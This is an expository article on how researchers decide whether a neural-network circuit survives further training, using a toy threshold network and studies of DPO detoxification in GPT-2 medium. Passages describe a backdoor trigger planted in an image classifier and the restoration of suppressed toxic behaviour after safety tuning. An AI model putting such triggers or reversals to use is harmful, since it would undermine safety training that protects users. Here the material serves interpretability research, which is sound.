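# When a neural circuit counts as the same one after further training

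## What a circuit is and why "the same circuit" needs a criterion

In a trained artificial neural network, a circuit is a small part that carries out one identifiable task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift. Circuits are the main object of study in mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

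Most of this work concerns one version of a model, but language models go through several. A developer first trains a base model to predict text. Further training then adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to produce a tuned model that follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or refuses dangerous requests. Anyone who has worked out a circuit in the base model will want to know whether it is still there in the tuned one. Published answers vary. The related-work survey in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists one study in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit, another in which it acted as a thin wrapper around existing abilities, and a third in which training routed around a pretrained ability and left it in place. All three results could be described as "the mechanism survived", but the phrase would mean something different each time.

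### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, but later layers can use whatever earlier layers have added to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

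Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes proportions for that token and the ones before it, mixes information from their positions in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's vector. Which positions a head draws on is separate from what it copies from them, as Elhage and colleagues stress, so training could in principle change one without the other. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

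Each layer has a small feedforward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons work on one position at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. The simplest such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many language models use smoother variants.

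Every head and neuron has an address, such as head 3 in layer 21, and any part of the network with an address counts as a component. A feature direction, by contrast, is a direction in the space of internal values, or activations, that stands for some property of the input or of the planned output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes heads and neurons as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables the model uses. Anyone can list a model's components from its specification, but a claim about a feature needs evidence.

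### Circuits

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. They studied image recognition and could see from the weights how a network builds, for example, a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a coarser definition for a language model. They treated the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the paths between them as edges, and defined a circuit as the part of the graph responsible for some behaviour.

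Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. They traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before (here, John). A second group uses that signal to reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

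A circuit of 26 heads is too large to compute by hand, so the example here is a much smaller one, the threshold network. It outputs how far a number *x* lies outside the interval from -1 to 1. It first computes an incoming signal *a* = *s*·*x*, with *s* = 1. Two units then compute *h1* = ReLU(*a* - 1) and *h2* = ReLU(-*a* - 1). Their sum is *y* = *h1* + *h2*, and the network outputs *r*·*y*, with *r* = 1.

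| *x* | *a* | *h1* | *h2* | *y* | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(-3) = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | ReLU(-0.5) = 0 | ReLU(-1.5) = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| -3 | -3 | ReLU(-4) = 0 | ReLU(2) = 2 | 2 | 2 |

The number 2 is 1 above the interval, -3 is 2 below it, and 0.5 is inside. Unit *h1* handles numbers that are too high, and *h2* handles numbers that are too low. In a language model, the two units would be neurons, *s* would stand for how earlier layers prepare the signal, and *r* for what later layers do with the result. Both multipliers are 1, so they don't affect the numbers yet, but further training could change either one.

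### Patching and faithfulness

Real models don't come with circuit diagrams, so researchers have to identify the parts of a circuit by experiment. The standard tool is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark.

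We can do the same experiment on the threshold network. We first run it on *x* = 2 and save its activations, then run it on *x* = 0.5 and overwrite *h1* with its saved value of 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, so restoring *h1* is sufficient to bring back the behaviour at *x* = 2. In the other direction, we run the network on *x* = 2 and overwrite *h1* with 0, its value at *x* = 0.5. The output falls from 1 to 0, so *h1* is necessary for the behaviour at *x* = 2. Overwriting *h2* in either direction changes nothing, because *h2* is 0 in both runs.

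*h2* is still part of the circuit, since at *x* = -3 it alone computes the output. Patching reveals only the components that handle the difference between the two inputs, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that its results apply only to the chosen inputs.

They also show that tests of sufficiency and necessity can identify different components. Restoring A alone has no effect if a component needs input from both A and B, and breaking A alone has no effect if either input is enough. Wang and colleagues found the second pattern in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads copy the name to the output only when the usual heads are disabled. A circuit can therefore include backup components that an ordinary run doesn't reveal.

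Circuit discovery uses patching to score every component or connection by its effect on the task, then keeps those above a cut-off. Testing connections one at a time is slow in a large model, so several methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) collects thirteen discovery algorithms in one software library.

A researcher then checks the result by switching off everything outside the circuit and measuring the share of the full model's task performance that remains. This share is called faithfulness and equals F(C)/F(M), where F(C) is the performance of the circuit alone and F(M) is that of the full model. A value of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

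Switching off part of a network can mean setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the usual average, so they used averages instead.

The choice of how to switch components off can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness, as the threshold network shows. Suppose the proposed circuit is *h1* alone, and faithfulness is the fraction of exactly right answers on the three inputs in the table. With *h2* set to zero, the network is right on 2 and 0.5 and wrong on -3, so faithfulness is 2/3. With *h2* set to its average over the three inputs, which is 2/3, the network gives 5/3, 2/3 and 2/3, all wrong, so faithfulness is 0. A measure that gave partial credit for near misses would narrow the gap, but the problem also occurs in real models.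 Seth and colleagues note that changing how components are switched off can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "circuit" as an operational term. The circuit a researcher finds depends on how they draw the graph, select the connections and measure faithfulness. A comparison between a base model and a tuned model depends on the same choices, so a difference in procedure can be mistaken for a difference between the models.

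### What further training changes

Further training starts from the base model's weights and shifts them in many small steps. The main methods differ in what drives the steps.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers, and each training step makes the next token of those answers more probable. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of the weight change and can be combined with any of these methods. It freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, the product of two narrow matrices, so the total change stays within a few directions.

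The methods also differ in how many weights they change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and preference methods left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticised their test for whether a weight had changed. With a corrected test, it still found more unchanged weights after reinforcement learning (36% to 92%) than after supervised fine-tuning (typically 0.6% to 18.8%).

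### One lineage or two unrelated models

A researcher who asks whether two models have the same circuit may be asking about persistence, meaning whether a particular circuit found in a base model is still in place after that model is trained further. The question can also be about similarity, when two models never shared any weights and the researcher wants to know whether both ended up with circuits of the same kind.

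Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form across different networks, which is a claim about similarity. They had seen curve detectors in several image models, though they called their evidence anecdotal. Similarity does not show that a circuit persisted through further training, because training could destroy the circuit and build a similar one elsewhere in the same network.

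Persistence looks much the easier of the two to check because of how components are numbered. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. If a researcher retrained the same architecture on the same data from a different random start, they would have no reason to expect head 3 of a layer to do the same job as before. Trott adds in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that head 2 is no "closer" to head 1 than head 4 is.

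Trott tested the point on heads that direct attention to the immediately preceding token, using four sizes of the Pythia language models with nine random starts each. He measured only where the heads directed attention, not what they contributed to the output. The heads emerged at about the same stage of training across the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their location varied considerably from one start to the next. Matching heads across unrelated models therefore requires some criterion other than location, and Trott proposes five, with function as the minimum.

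Components are easy to match between a base model and its tuned version, because tuning starts from an exact copy and never renumbers the heads. Head 3 in layer 21 is still head 3 in layer 21 afterwards. A researcher can therefore take the list of components in the base model's circuit and test the same addresses in the tuned model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) does this for a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. But the head at a given address may now do something else, or it may do the same thing as before while new components elsewhere do most of the task. Shared addresses make it easy to test persistence in many ways, but the researcher still has to choose which test decides whether the circuit is the same.

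### Six criteria

Studies of persistence rely, often without saying so, on one or more of the following criteria.

- Weight criterion: the circuit survived if the parameters that make it up are unchanged or nearly so.
- Behaviour criterion: the circuit survived if its input-output function is preserved on a stated set of inputs.
- Direction criterion: the circuit survived if the feature directions it uses are matched in the tuned model.
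- Overlap criterion: the circuit survived if circuit discovery returns mostly the same components or connections.
- Causal-role criterion: the circuit survived if the same components still do the same jobs under intervention.
- Algorithm criterion: the circuit survived if the tuned model carries out the same sequence of computations, in whatever components.

Different criteria can disagree about the same pair of models, and even a single criterion can give two answers when applied at two levels of detail. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared the 200 neurons that a discovery method selected for a task in a base model with the 200 it selected in the instruction-tuned version. For questions about capital cities in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, only 29 neurons appeared in both sets. Across three tasks and two model families, the shared portion ranged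 from 8.5% to 29%.

Most of each circuit's original neurons were no longer in it after tuning. But the neurons were in the same few late layers before and after, so a comparison by layer would count the circuits as the same. The layer comparison is weaker evidence here because all three tasks had this late-layer pattern in the tuned Llama model, so the pattern can hardly identify the circuit for any one task. A criterion based on behaviour would still count the circuit as preserved if both versions of the model name the same capitals, however few neurons the circuits share.

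## Sameness as unchanged weights

The most direct way to argue that a circuit survived further training is to show that its weights are unchanged or nearly so. Checking this weight criterion requires only comparing each weight with its counterpart in the base model, without prompts or patching.

To say that a model's weights are nearly unchanged, we need a way to measure the change. Let θ be the base model's weights written as one long vector, and θ′ the tuned model's. One common measure is their cosine similarity, (θ·θ′) / (‖θ‖ ‖θ′‖), where θ·θ′ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The other common measure is the norm of the difference, ‖θ′ - θ‖, which is the length of the change. Some researchers, such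 as Mukherjee and colleagues, instead count the weights that stayed the same.

The two units of the threshold network have six weights between them: incoming weights of 1 and -1, added constants of -1 and -1 (which set the thresholds), and outgoing weights of 1 and 1. In that order, the list is (1, -1, -1, -1, 1, 1). If training doubled every entry, the cosine between the old and new lists would still be 1, although the output would quadruple, because doubled units would feed doubled outgoing weights. The norm of the difference would be 2.45, but that number is hard to interpret alone, because it equals the norm of the original list here and would be negligible in a model with billions of weights. A cosine near 1 can also mislead when the two lists have equal norms, since a cosine of 0.99 allows a change whose norm is about 14% of the original list's.

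### Different weights, same function

Suppose the two units swap roles, so that *h1* now handles the numbers that are too low and *h2* those that are too high. The list becomes (-1, 1, -1, -1, 1, 1). The network adds the two units' outputs, so every answer is the same as before, but the cosine between the new list and the original is 2/6, or 0.33.

Doubling the units' incoming weights and constants and halving their outgoing weights, without swapping the units, gives (2, -2, -2, -2, 0.5, 0.5). At *x* = 2, *h1* is ReLU(4 - 2) = 2 and contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1, as before. The function is again identical for every *x*, and the cosine with the original weights is 0.90. Swapping the units as well lowers it to 0.10. Unchanged weights are therefore not necessary for the circuit to do exactly what it did.

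These moves are parameter symmetries, meaning changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for rescaling. A unit with incoming weights *w*, constant *b* and outgoing weights *a* can change to (α*w*, α*b*, *a*/α) for any positive α, provided that its activation function satisfies σ(α*z*) = ασ(*z*). ReLU meets this condition, but the GELU function in GPT-2 does not, so rescaling preserves the function only approximately there. Swapping units works with any activation function, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. A layer of *d* units has *d*! orderings, so each MLP layer in GPT-2 medium, with 4,096 neurons, has 4,096! orderings.

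Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe the symmetries of attention in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Reordering a layer's heads along with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. Each head also decides where to attend by comparing a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from others, and the result depends only on the product of the query and key weights. Any invertible matrix applied to the query weights can therefore be canceled by a change to the key weights. Two heads could attend identically even though their query weights had almost no resemblance.

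Two networks can compute the same function even if no swap or rescaling turns one into the other. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 0, which outputs 0 for every input whether its bias is 0 or -1.

### Whether further training makes such moves

Equivalent sets of weights matter for persistence only if further training can carry a model from one to another. Training looks very unlikely to swap two units. It proceeds in small steps, and halfway between the original threshold network and its swapped twin the list is (0, 0, -1, -1, 1, 1). Both units then compute ReLU(-1) = 0, and the network outputs 0 for every input. An indirect route wouldn't help here, because the incoming weight of *h1* has to cross zero between 1 and -1, and at that point the unit can't respond to *x*. Neurons in a language model have many incoming weights and could in principle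 avoid that point, but there is little reason to expect steps that each reduce the error to take them along such a path.

The halfway test also works on real networks. Researchers evaluate networks along the straight line between two sets of weights and check whether performance collapses anywhere on it. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) did this for image classifiers trained separately from different random starts. After reordering one network's units to match the other's, it could join two networks of the same design along a straight line without any rise in error. Separately trained networks need this reordering, which fits Trott's finding that equivalent heads appear in different places in the network.

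Networks from one line of training seem not to need it. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) continued pre-training a language model in four stages on text from new domains, then used a scientific classification task to test models along the straight lines between the versions' weights. It concluded that successive versions probably lie in the same basin, a connected region of low error. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) cites Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) for the same claim about fine-tuned models and calls it a theorem, though their evidence was experimental.

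Rescaling is harder to exclude, since every intermediate value of α gives the same function and the error never rises along the way. But because the error is flat in that direction, its gradient doesn't push the weights along it. As a result, when a ReLU unit is trained by plain gradient descent with very small steps, the sum of the squared incoming weights and squared constant, minus the squared outgoing weight, never changes. Zhao and colleagues connect symmetries to conserved quantities of this kind. For *h1* the quantity is 1 + 1 - 1 = 1. After doubling and halving it would be 4 + 4 - 0.25 = 7.75, so idealised training could never get from one to the other. Practical optimisers take larger steps, adjust each weight's gradient separately and often shrink the weights as they go, so the quantity can drift somewhat.

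This evidence is indirect, and no published study seems to have searched directly for swapped or rescaled neurons in tuned language models. Still, the evidence suggests that a low cosine similarity between the weights of a base model and its tuned version usually reflects a real change, though it means very little between two unrelated models.

### Same weights, different function

The more serious problem for the weight criterion is that a circuit's weights can stay the same while its answers change. Suppose further training lowers *s*, the threshold network's stand-in for the work of earlier layers, from 1 to 0.3 and changes nothing else. At *x* = 3, the signal is now 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the answer drops from 2 to 0. The answer is now 0 for every *x* between -3 and 3.

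| version | weights of the two units | cosine | norm of difference | output at *x* = 2 | output at *x* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | (1, -1, -1, -1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| units swapped | (-1, 1, -1, -1, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 2.83 | 1 | 9 |
| rescaled | (2, -2, -2, -2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.90 | 2.12 | 1 | 9 |
| *s* = 0.3 | (1, -1, -1, -1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The units are intact. If we set *a* to 2 by hand, they give 1, as before. At *x* = 10 the signal reaches 3 and the circuit fires again, although its answer is 2 instead of 9. Comparing the units' weights would show no change, but testing the tuned network only on small numbers would suggest that the circuit was gone. A circuit in this state is intact but bypassed, meaning that it could still do its job, but for some inputs the rest of the network no longer sends it the signals that activate it.

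Even with *s* and the output multiplier *r* added to the list, making eight entries, the *s* = 0.3 version has the highest cosine with the original, although it is the only version that gives wrong answers. Its cosine is 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the rescaled network and 0.50 for the swapped one.

If all eight numbers had stayed exactly the same, the function would have stayed the same too. The weight criterion therefore fails to guarantee sameness for two reasons. It may cover only part of what the output depends on, and it allows small changes that may have large effects. Low-rank adaptation is a clear example of the first problem, since it leaves the original matrices unchanged by design.

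### Toxic text in GPT-2 medium

A well-known case of both problems comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied how preference optimisation makes GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, less toxic.

They first looked for the parts of the base model that promote toxic words. They trained a simple classifier on the model's last-layer activations, which distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy, and used its weights as a direction for toxicity. They then picked the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors aligned best with that direction. Several of these vectors, when projected onto the vocabulary, gave high scores to insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's residual stream lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, so the vectors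 did affect the behaviour.

Lee and colleagues then built 24,576 pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not, and trained the model to prefer the non-toxic one. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, with only a slight loss of general language quality. Every parameter in the tuned model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the base model. The average norm of the difference was below 0.00001, except in the final layer that turns activations into word scores, where it was below 0.001. The toxic vectors barely changed, but the neurons that write them fired less.

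Lee and colleagues attributed the drop to an offset in the residual stream. A neuron fires when the stream points far enough in the direction of its incoming weights, and tuning had moved the stream away from the directions that activate the toxic neurons. This is roughly like lowering *s* in the threshold network, except that lowering *s* shrinks the signal, while tuning GPT-2 shifted it.

The offset came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and GELU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative output instead of zero. Training moved many neurons' vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the offset, and the negative outputs reversed the direction of the effect. Small changes in the same direction add up much faster in the output than in a weight comparison. If 10,000 vectors each move by 0.001 in the same direction and each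 neuron has an activation of -0.1, the stream shifts by 1, although the norm of the whole weight change is only 0.1.

Lee and colleagues also restored the toxic behaviour in the tuned model, which supports their view that training had left the underlying capacity in place.

### What the reanalysis corrected

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, retested the explanation more directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is the method Lee and colleagues had used. The paper covers GPT-2 medium and three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, all trained on the same 24,576 pairs.

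If preference optimisation works by quieting the toxic neurons, quieting them by hand in the base model should give most of the same effect. Yang and colleagues took the 256 neurons best aligned with toxicity in each base model and patched in their average activations from the tuned model. This produced 24% of the toxicity reduction from training in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral, about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

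Most of the reduction in toxicity came from neurons that Lee and colleagues had not counted. After tuning, between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons moved the residual stream slightly away from the toxicity direction. The rest moved it towards that direction, but the net effect was a shift away. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved the stream away into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Lee and colleagues' account covered only neurons with toxic vectors and positive activations. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity about as much as training did in Llama and Gemma, and more than training did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral.

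That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because Yang and colleagues chose neurons that had moved away from toxicity and left out those that had moved towards it. Their grouping also relies on a single direction to represent toxicity. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, many neurons counted as toxic on one and anti-toxic on another. The more important finding is the small share explained by the toxic neurons, which doesn't depend on the four groups.

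The reanalysis is consistent with the observation about weights. In all four models, the MLP vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions. The toxic neurons are still there and fire less, so "intact but bypassed" remains a fair description of them. But that description explains less than it seemed to, because the neurons' lower activation accounts for a minority of the behavioural change in every model, and for almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. A researcher could correctly establish that a circuit is intact but bypassed and still be wrong to think that the bypass is what changed the model's behaviour.

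### Comparing weights without the symmetries

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose a mathematical measure, tensor similarity, that avoids the false alarms from swapped and rescaled units in at least some networks. They want it to depend only on the model and not on a sample of inputs, to ignore changes that don't affect the function, and to be practical to compute for large networks.

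The method in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) needs bilinear layers, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input, with no ReLU or GELU. The paper reports that these layers perform competitively with standard ones. For example, suppose a layer has one input *x* and two units. The first computes *x* times *x* and has an outgoing weight of 1, and the second computes *x* times 1 and has an outgoing weight of 3. The output is *x*² + 3*x*, and the coefficients 1 and 3 describe the function completely. They stay the same if we swap the units, or if the first unit instead computes 2*x* times *x* and has an outgoing weight of 0.5.

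With many inputs, the coefficients form a three-dimensional table, or tensor. Its entry for output *i* and inputs *j* and *k* is the sum over all units *u* of *D*(*i*,*u*) *L*(*u*,*j*) *R*(*u*,*k*), where *L* and *R* hold the two sets of incoming weights and *D* the outgoing ones. Reordering the units doesn't change the sum, and any rescaling cancels in the product. Two networks with the same outputs can still have different tables, because *x*₁ times *x*₂ equals *x*₂ times *x*₁ and the coefficient can be split between the two corresponding entries in any way. Tensor similarity therefore averages the two entries before taking the cosine between the two models' tables. It equals 1 exactly when one model's output is a positive multiple of the other's.

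Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a version that weights the entries so that the score matches the two models' average agreement over random inputs drawn from a bell curve. They can calculate this score from the weights without running the models on any input. For deeper networks, they work through the layers one at a time, so they never have to write out the full table.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on several kinds of training. In one, a single bilinear layer learned to add numbers modulo 113. Such networks often show grokking, where a model memorises its training examples and much later suddenly becomes accurate on new ones. By comparing checkpoints, they found that the function kept reorganising after accuracy on new examples had jumped to 100%. The internal frequencies the network uses to add settled only near the end of training.

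In a test closer to the question of persistence, they trained an image model to read digits, then continued training with a backdoor, adding a small black diamond to the corner of 10% of the images and changing their labels to 9. The model learned to answer 9 to 96% of the stamped images, while its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. To see how clearly each measure detected the change, they subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides of the backdoor's introduction from the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side. Comparing outputs on ordinary images gave a gap of 0.09. The plain cosine of the weights gave 0.15, tensor similarity gave 0.24, and tensor similarity for the digit 9 alone gave 0.43. Comparing outputs on stamped images gave 0.62, but only someone who already knew about the diamond could run that comparison.

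The plain cosine did fairly well here, which fits the evidence that continued training doesn't shuffle units. The online summary of *When Are Two Networks the Same?* attributes its lower score to the ambiguity between *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₂*x*₁, not to swaps or rescalings. Unlike tensor similarity, the plain cosine counts the parts of the weights that cancel out. The summary also acknowledges that tensor similarity shows where two networks differ but not what the difference is.

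One reader of that summary raised the further concern that, for language models, a measure covering every possible input may be dominated by how they handle random strings that no user would type. The reply was that differences on random strings are worth detecting, and that the weighting could be changed to reflect a particular dataset.

Tensor similarity is restricted mainly by architecture. A network with ReLU or GELU units has no finite table of coefficients to compare, so the measure does not apply to GPT-2, Llama or most other models in use. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tested a transformer, but it was their own two-layer model with about 2.9 million parameters. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) aims to remove the effects of scaling and unit order for ordinary ReLU networks by normalising the weights and comparing the regions of input in which units are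 active. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues doubt that any practical measure can meet all three of their requirements for today's standard networks.

Where tensor similarity applies, it is calculated from the weights but compares behaviour over all inputs at once. It gives a perfect score to two networks with quite different parameters if they compute the same function. When applied to the whole network, it would also register a change like *s* = 0.3 that leaves the circuit's own weights alone. For an ordinary transformer, nobody can make this comparison from the weights, so researchers have to run both models and choose which inputs to try.

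## Sameness as preserved input-output behaviour

The behaviour criterion counts a circuit as surviving if its input-output function stays the same on a stated set of inputs. Anyone who can prompt two models can compare their answers without access to the weights. Comparing two versions of a circuit takes more work. Researchers who agree that "the behaviour survived" may have tested quite different things.

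### What has to match

The function being compared can be the whole model's or the circuit's. In the threshold network, the model's function maps *x* to *r*·*y*, and the circuit's function maps the incoming signal *a* to *y*. Lowering *s* to 0.3 changed only the model's function. Training can also change only the circuit's function. Suppose it doubles *s*, moves both thresholds from 1 to 2 and halves *r*. At *x* = 2, *a* is now 4, *h1* is 2, and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, as before. The model's other outputs are also unchanged. But if we set *a* to 2 by hand, the circuit now gives 0 instead of 1.

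The circuit may not have changed in any way that matters here. The signal doubled along with the thresholds, so an *a* of 2 now stands for a smaller number than it did before. Researchers face the same problem when they test a language model's circuit in isolation by patching base-model activations into a tuned model whose earlier layers have changed.

The choice of inputs can also determine whether two networks count as the same. The original network and the *s* = 0.3 version both give 0 for every *x* from -1 to 1, so a test limited to that range would show no difference. The backdoored image model kept its accuracy on ordinary digits and failed only on digits with the black diamond.

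A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can compare these probabilities directly, or compare only the resulting answers. Under greedy decoding, the model always continues with the most probable token. Training that raises the right token's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 changes the distribution a lot but leaves the greedy answer the same. A much smaller change can flip the answer, for example when the right token falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and a single other token rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

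Almost any change to the weights shifts the output probabilities slightly, so requiring an exact match isn't sensible. Researchers have to set a tolerance, such as a limit on the average divergence between the two models' outputs or on the drop in accuracy. But averages hide rare failures. If only 1% of the test prompts need the circuit and the tuned model fails them all, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

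### One function, two networks

Even if we settle all these choices in the strictest way and require the same output for every possible input, the criterion is still too weak, because two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways.

The two-stage version of the threshold network first computes the size of the signal, *m* = |*a*|, and then the answer, *y* = ReLU(*m* - 1). Two ReLU units can compute the first stage, since |*a*| = ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(-*a*). When *a* is positive, *m* - 1 equals *a* - 1, which is the input to *h1*'s ReLU in the original, and *h2* is 0. When *a* is negative, *m* - 1 equals -*a* - 1, which is the input to *h2*'s ReLU, and *h1* is 0. The two versions therefore give the same output for every input, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them.

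Patching can distinguish the two circuits. In the two-stage version, overwriting *m* with 4 sets the answer to 3, whatever *x* was. In the original, only *h1* and *h2* lie between the signal and the answer, and overwriting either one alone does not give the same control.

| *x* | answer of both versions | original, *h1* set to 3 | two-stage, *m* set to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
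| -3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

At *x* = -3, the original gives 5 because *h2* is still adding its own 2.

The difference could show up in behaviour after more training. Suppose a developer trains both versions on positive numbers only, to raise the threshold from 1 to 2. In the original, *h2* is inactive on positive numbers, so training doesn't change its threshold, and the answer at -3 stays at 2. The two-stage version uses one threshold for both positive and negative numbers, so if training raises it to 2, the answer at -3 drops to 1.

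### Wrappers and revival

The criterion can also be too strict, because a model may keep an ability internally after its outputs stop showing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) allow for this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They define a model as having a capability if, for every input of the relevant kind, a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer, even if the final output doesn't show it. They present this as an idealisation that real capabilities would meet only roughly.

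They tested the idea on models whose abilities they had chosen. Some came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights. Others were small transformers trained on strings from artificial grammars. In the main experiment, a grammar-trained model first learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*. Fine-tuning then taught it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding 1.

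Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper, a small, localised transformation on top of an intact capability. We can wrap the threshold network by adding a unit *w* = ReLU(*y*) and subtracting it from the output. The network then outputs *y* - *w* = 0 for every *x*. The circuit still computes *y* correctly, and deleting *w* restores the original outputs.

Similarly, after a grammar-trained model that had rarely seen *b* in pretraining was fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count *a* and damaged its new ability to count *b*. Linear classifiers trained on each layer's activations could still recover the number of *a*'s.

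Jain and colleagues also retrained the tuned models on the original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Where *b* had been common enough in pretraining, a model fine-tuned for 10,000 steps recovered the old task within 100 to 1,000 steps. Where *b* had been rare, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model, pretrained to count *b* and then taught to count *a*, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The rare-*b* models, which recovered more slowly, were also the ones in which pruning had most clearly exposed a wrapper.

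A more realistic version of the experiment used small language models trained on simple children's stories. The models were then trained, using three methods, to stop writing stories with a twist. The most effective method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning, the share rose to 56% or 44%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. The other two methods still left a twist in between 31% and 69% of stories, so reverse fine-tuning had less to restore.

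The original capability did not always survive. With a higher learning rate, the classifiers lost some of the information about *a* when *b* had been rare in pretraining. In a Tracr model, a higher learning rate changed which letters the attention heads looked at, provided the data did not allow counting *a* as a shortcut. Fast relearning is indirect evidence for an intact circuit, because the tuned weights are close to the base model's, and a short route back might exist even if training had damaged the circuit.

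Later work on preference optimisation supports the main claim but narrows it. Lee and colleagues could make GPT-2 medium produce the toxic text that training had suppressed, which is consistent with the wrapper account, but Yang and colleagues traced most of the change to neurons outside the bypassed circuit.

### How many attempts count as behaviour

Jain and colleagues asked whether an ability that seemed lost was still present in the model. Reinforcement learning usually raises the opposite question. The tuned model solves problems that the base model fails, and researchers disagree about whether the base model already had the ability.

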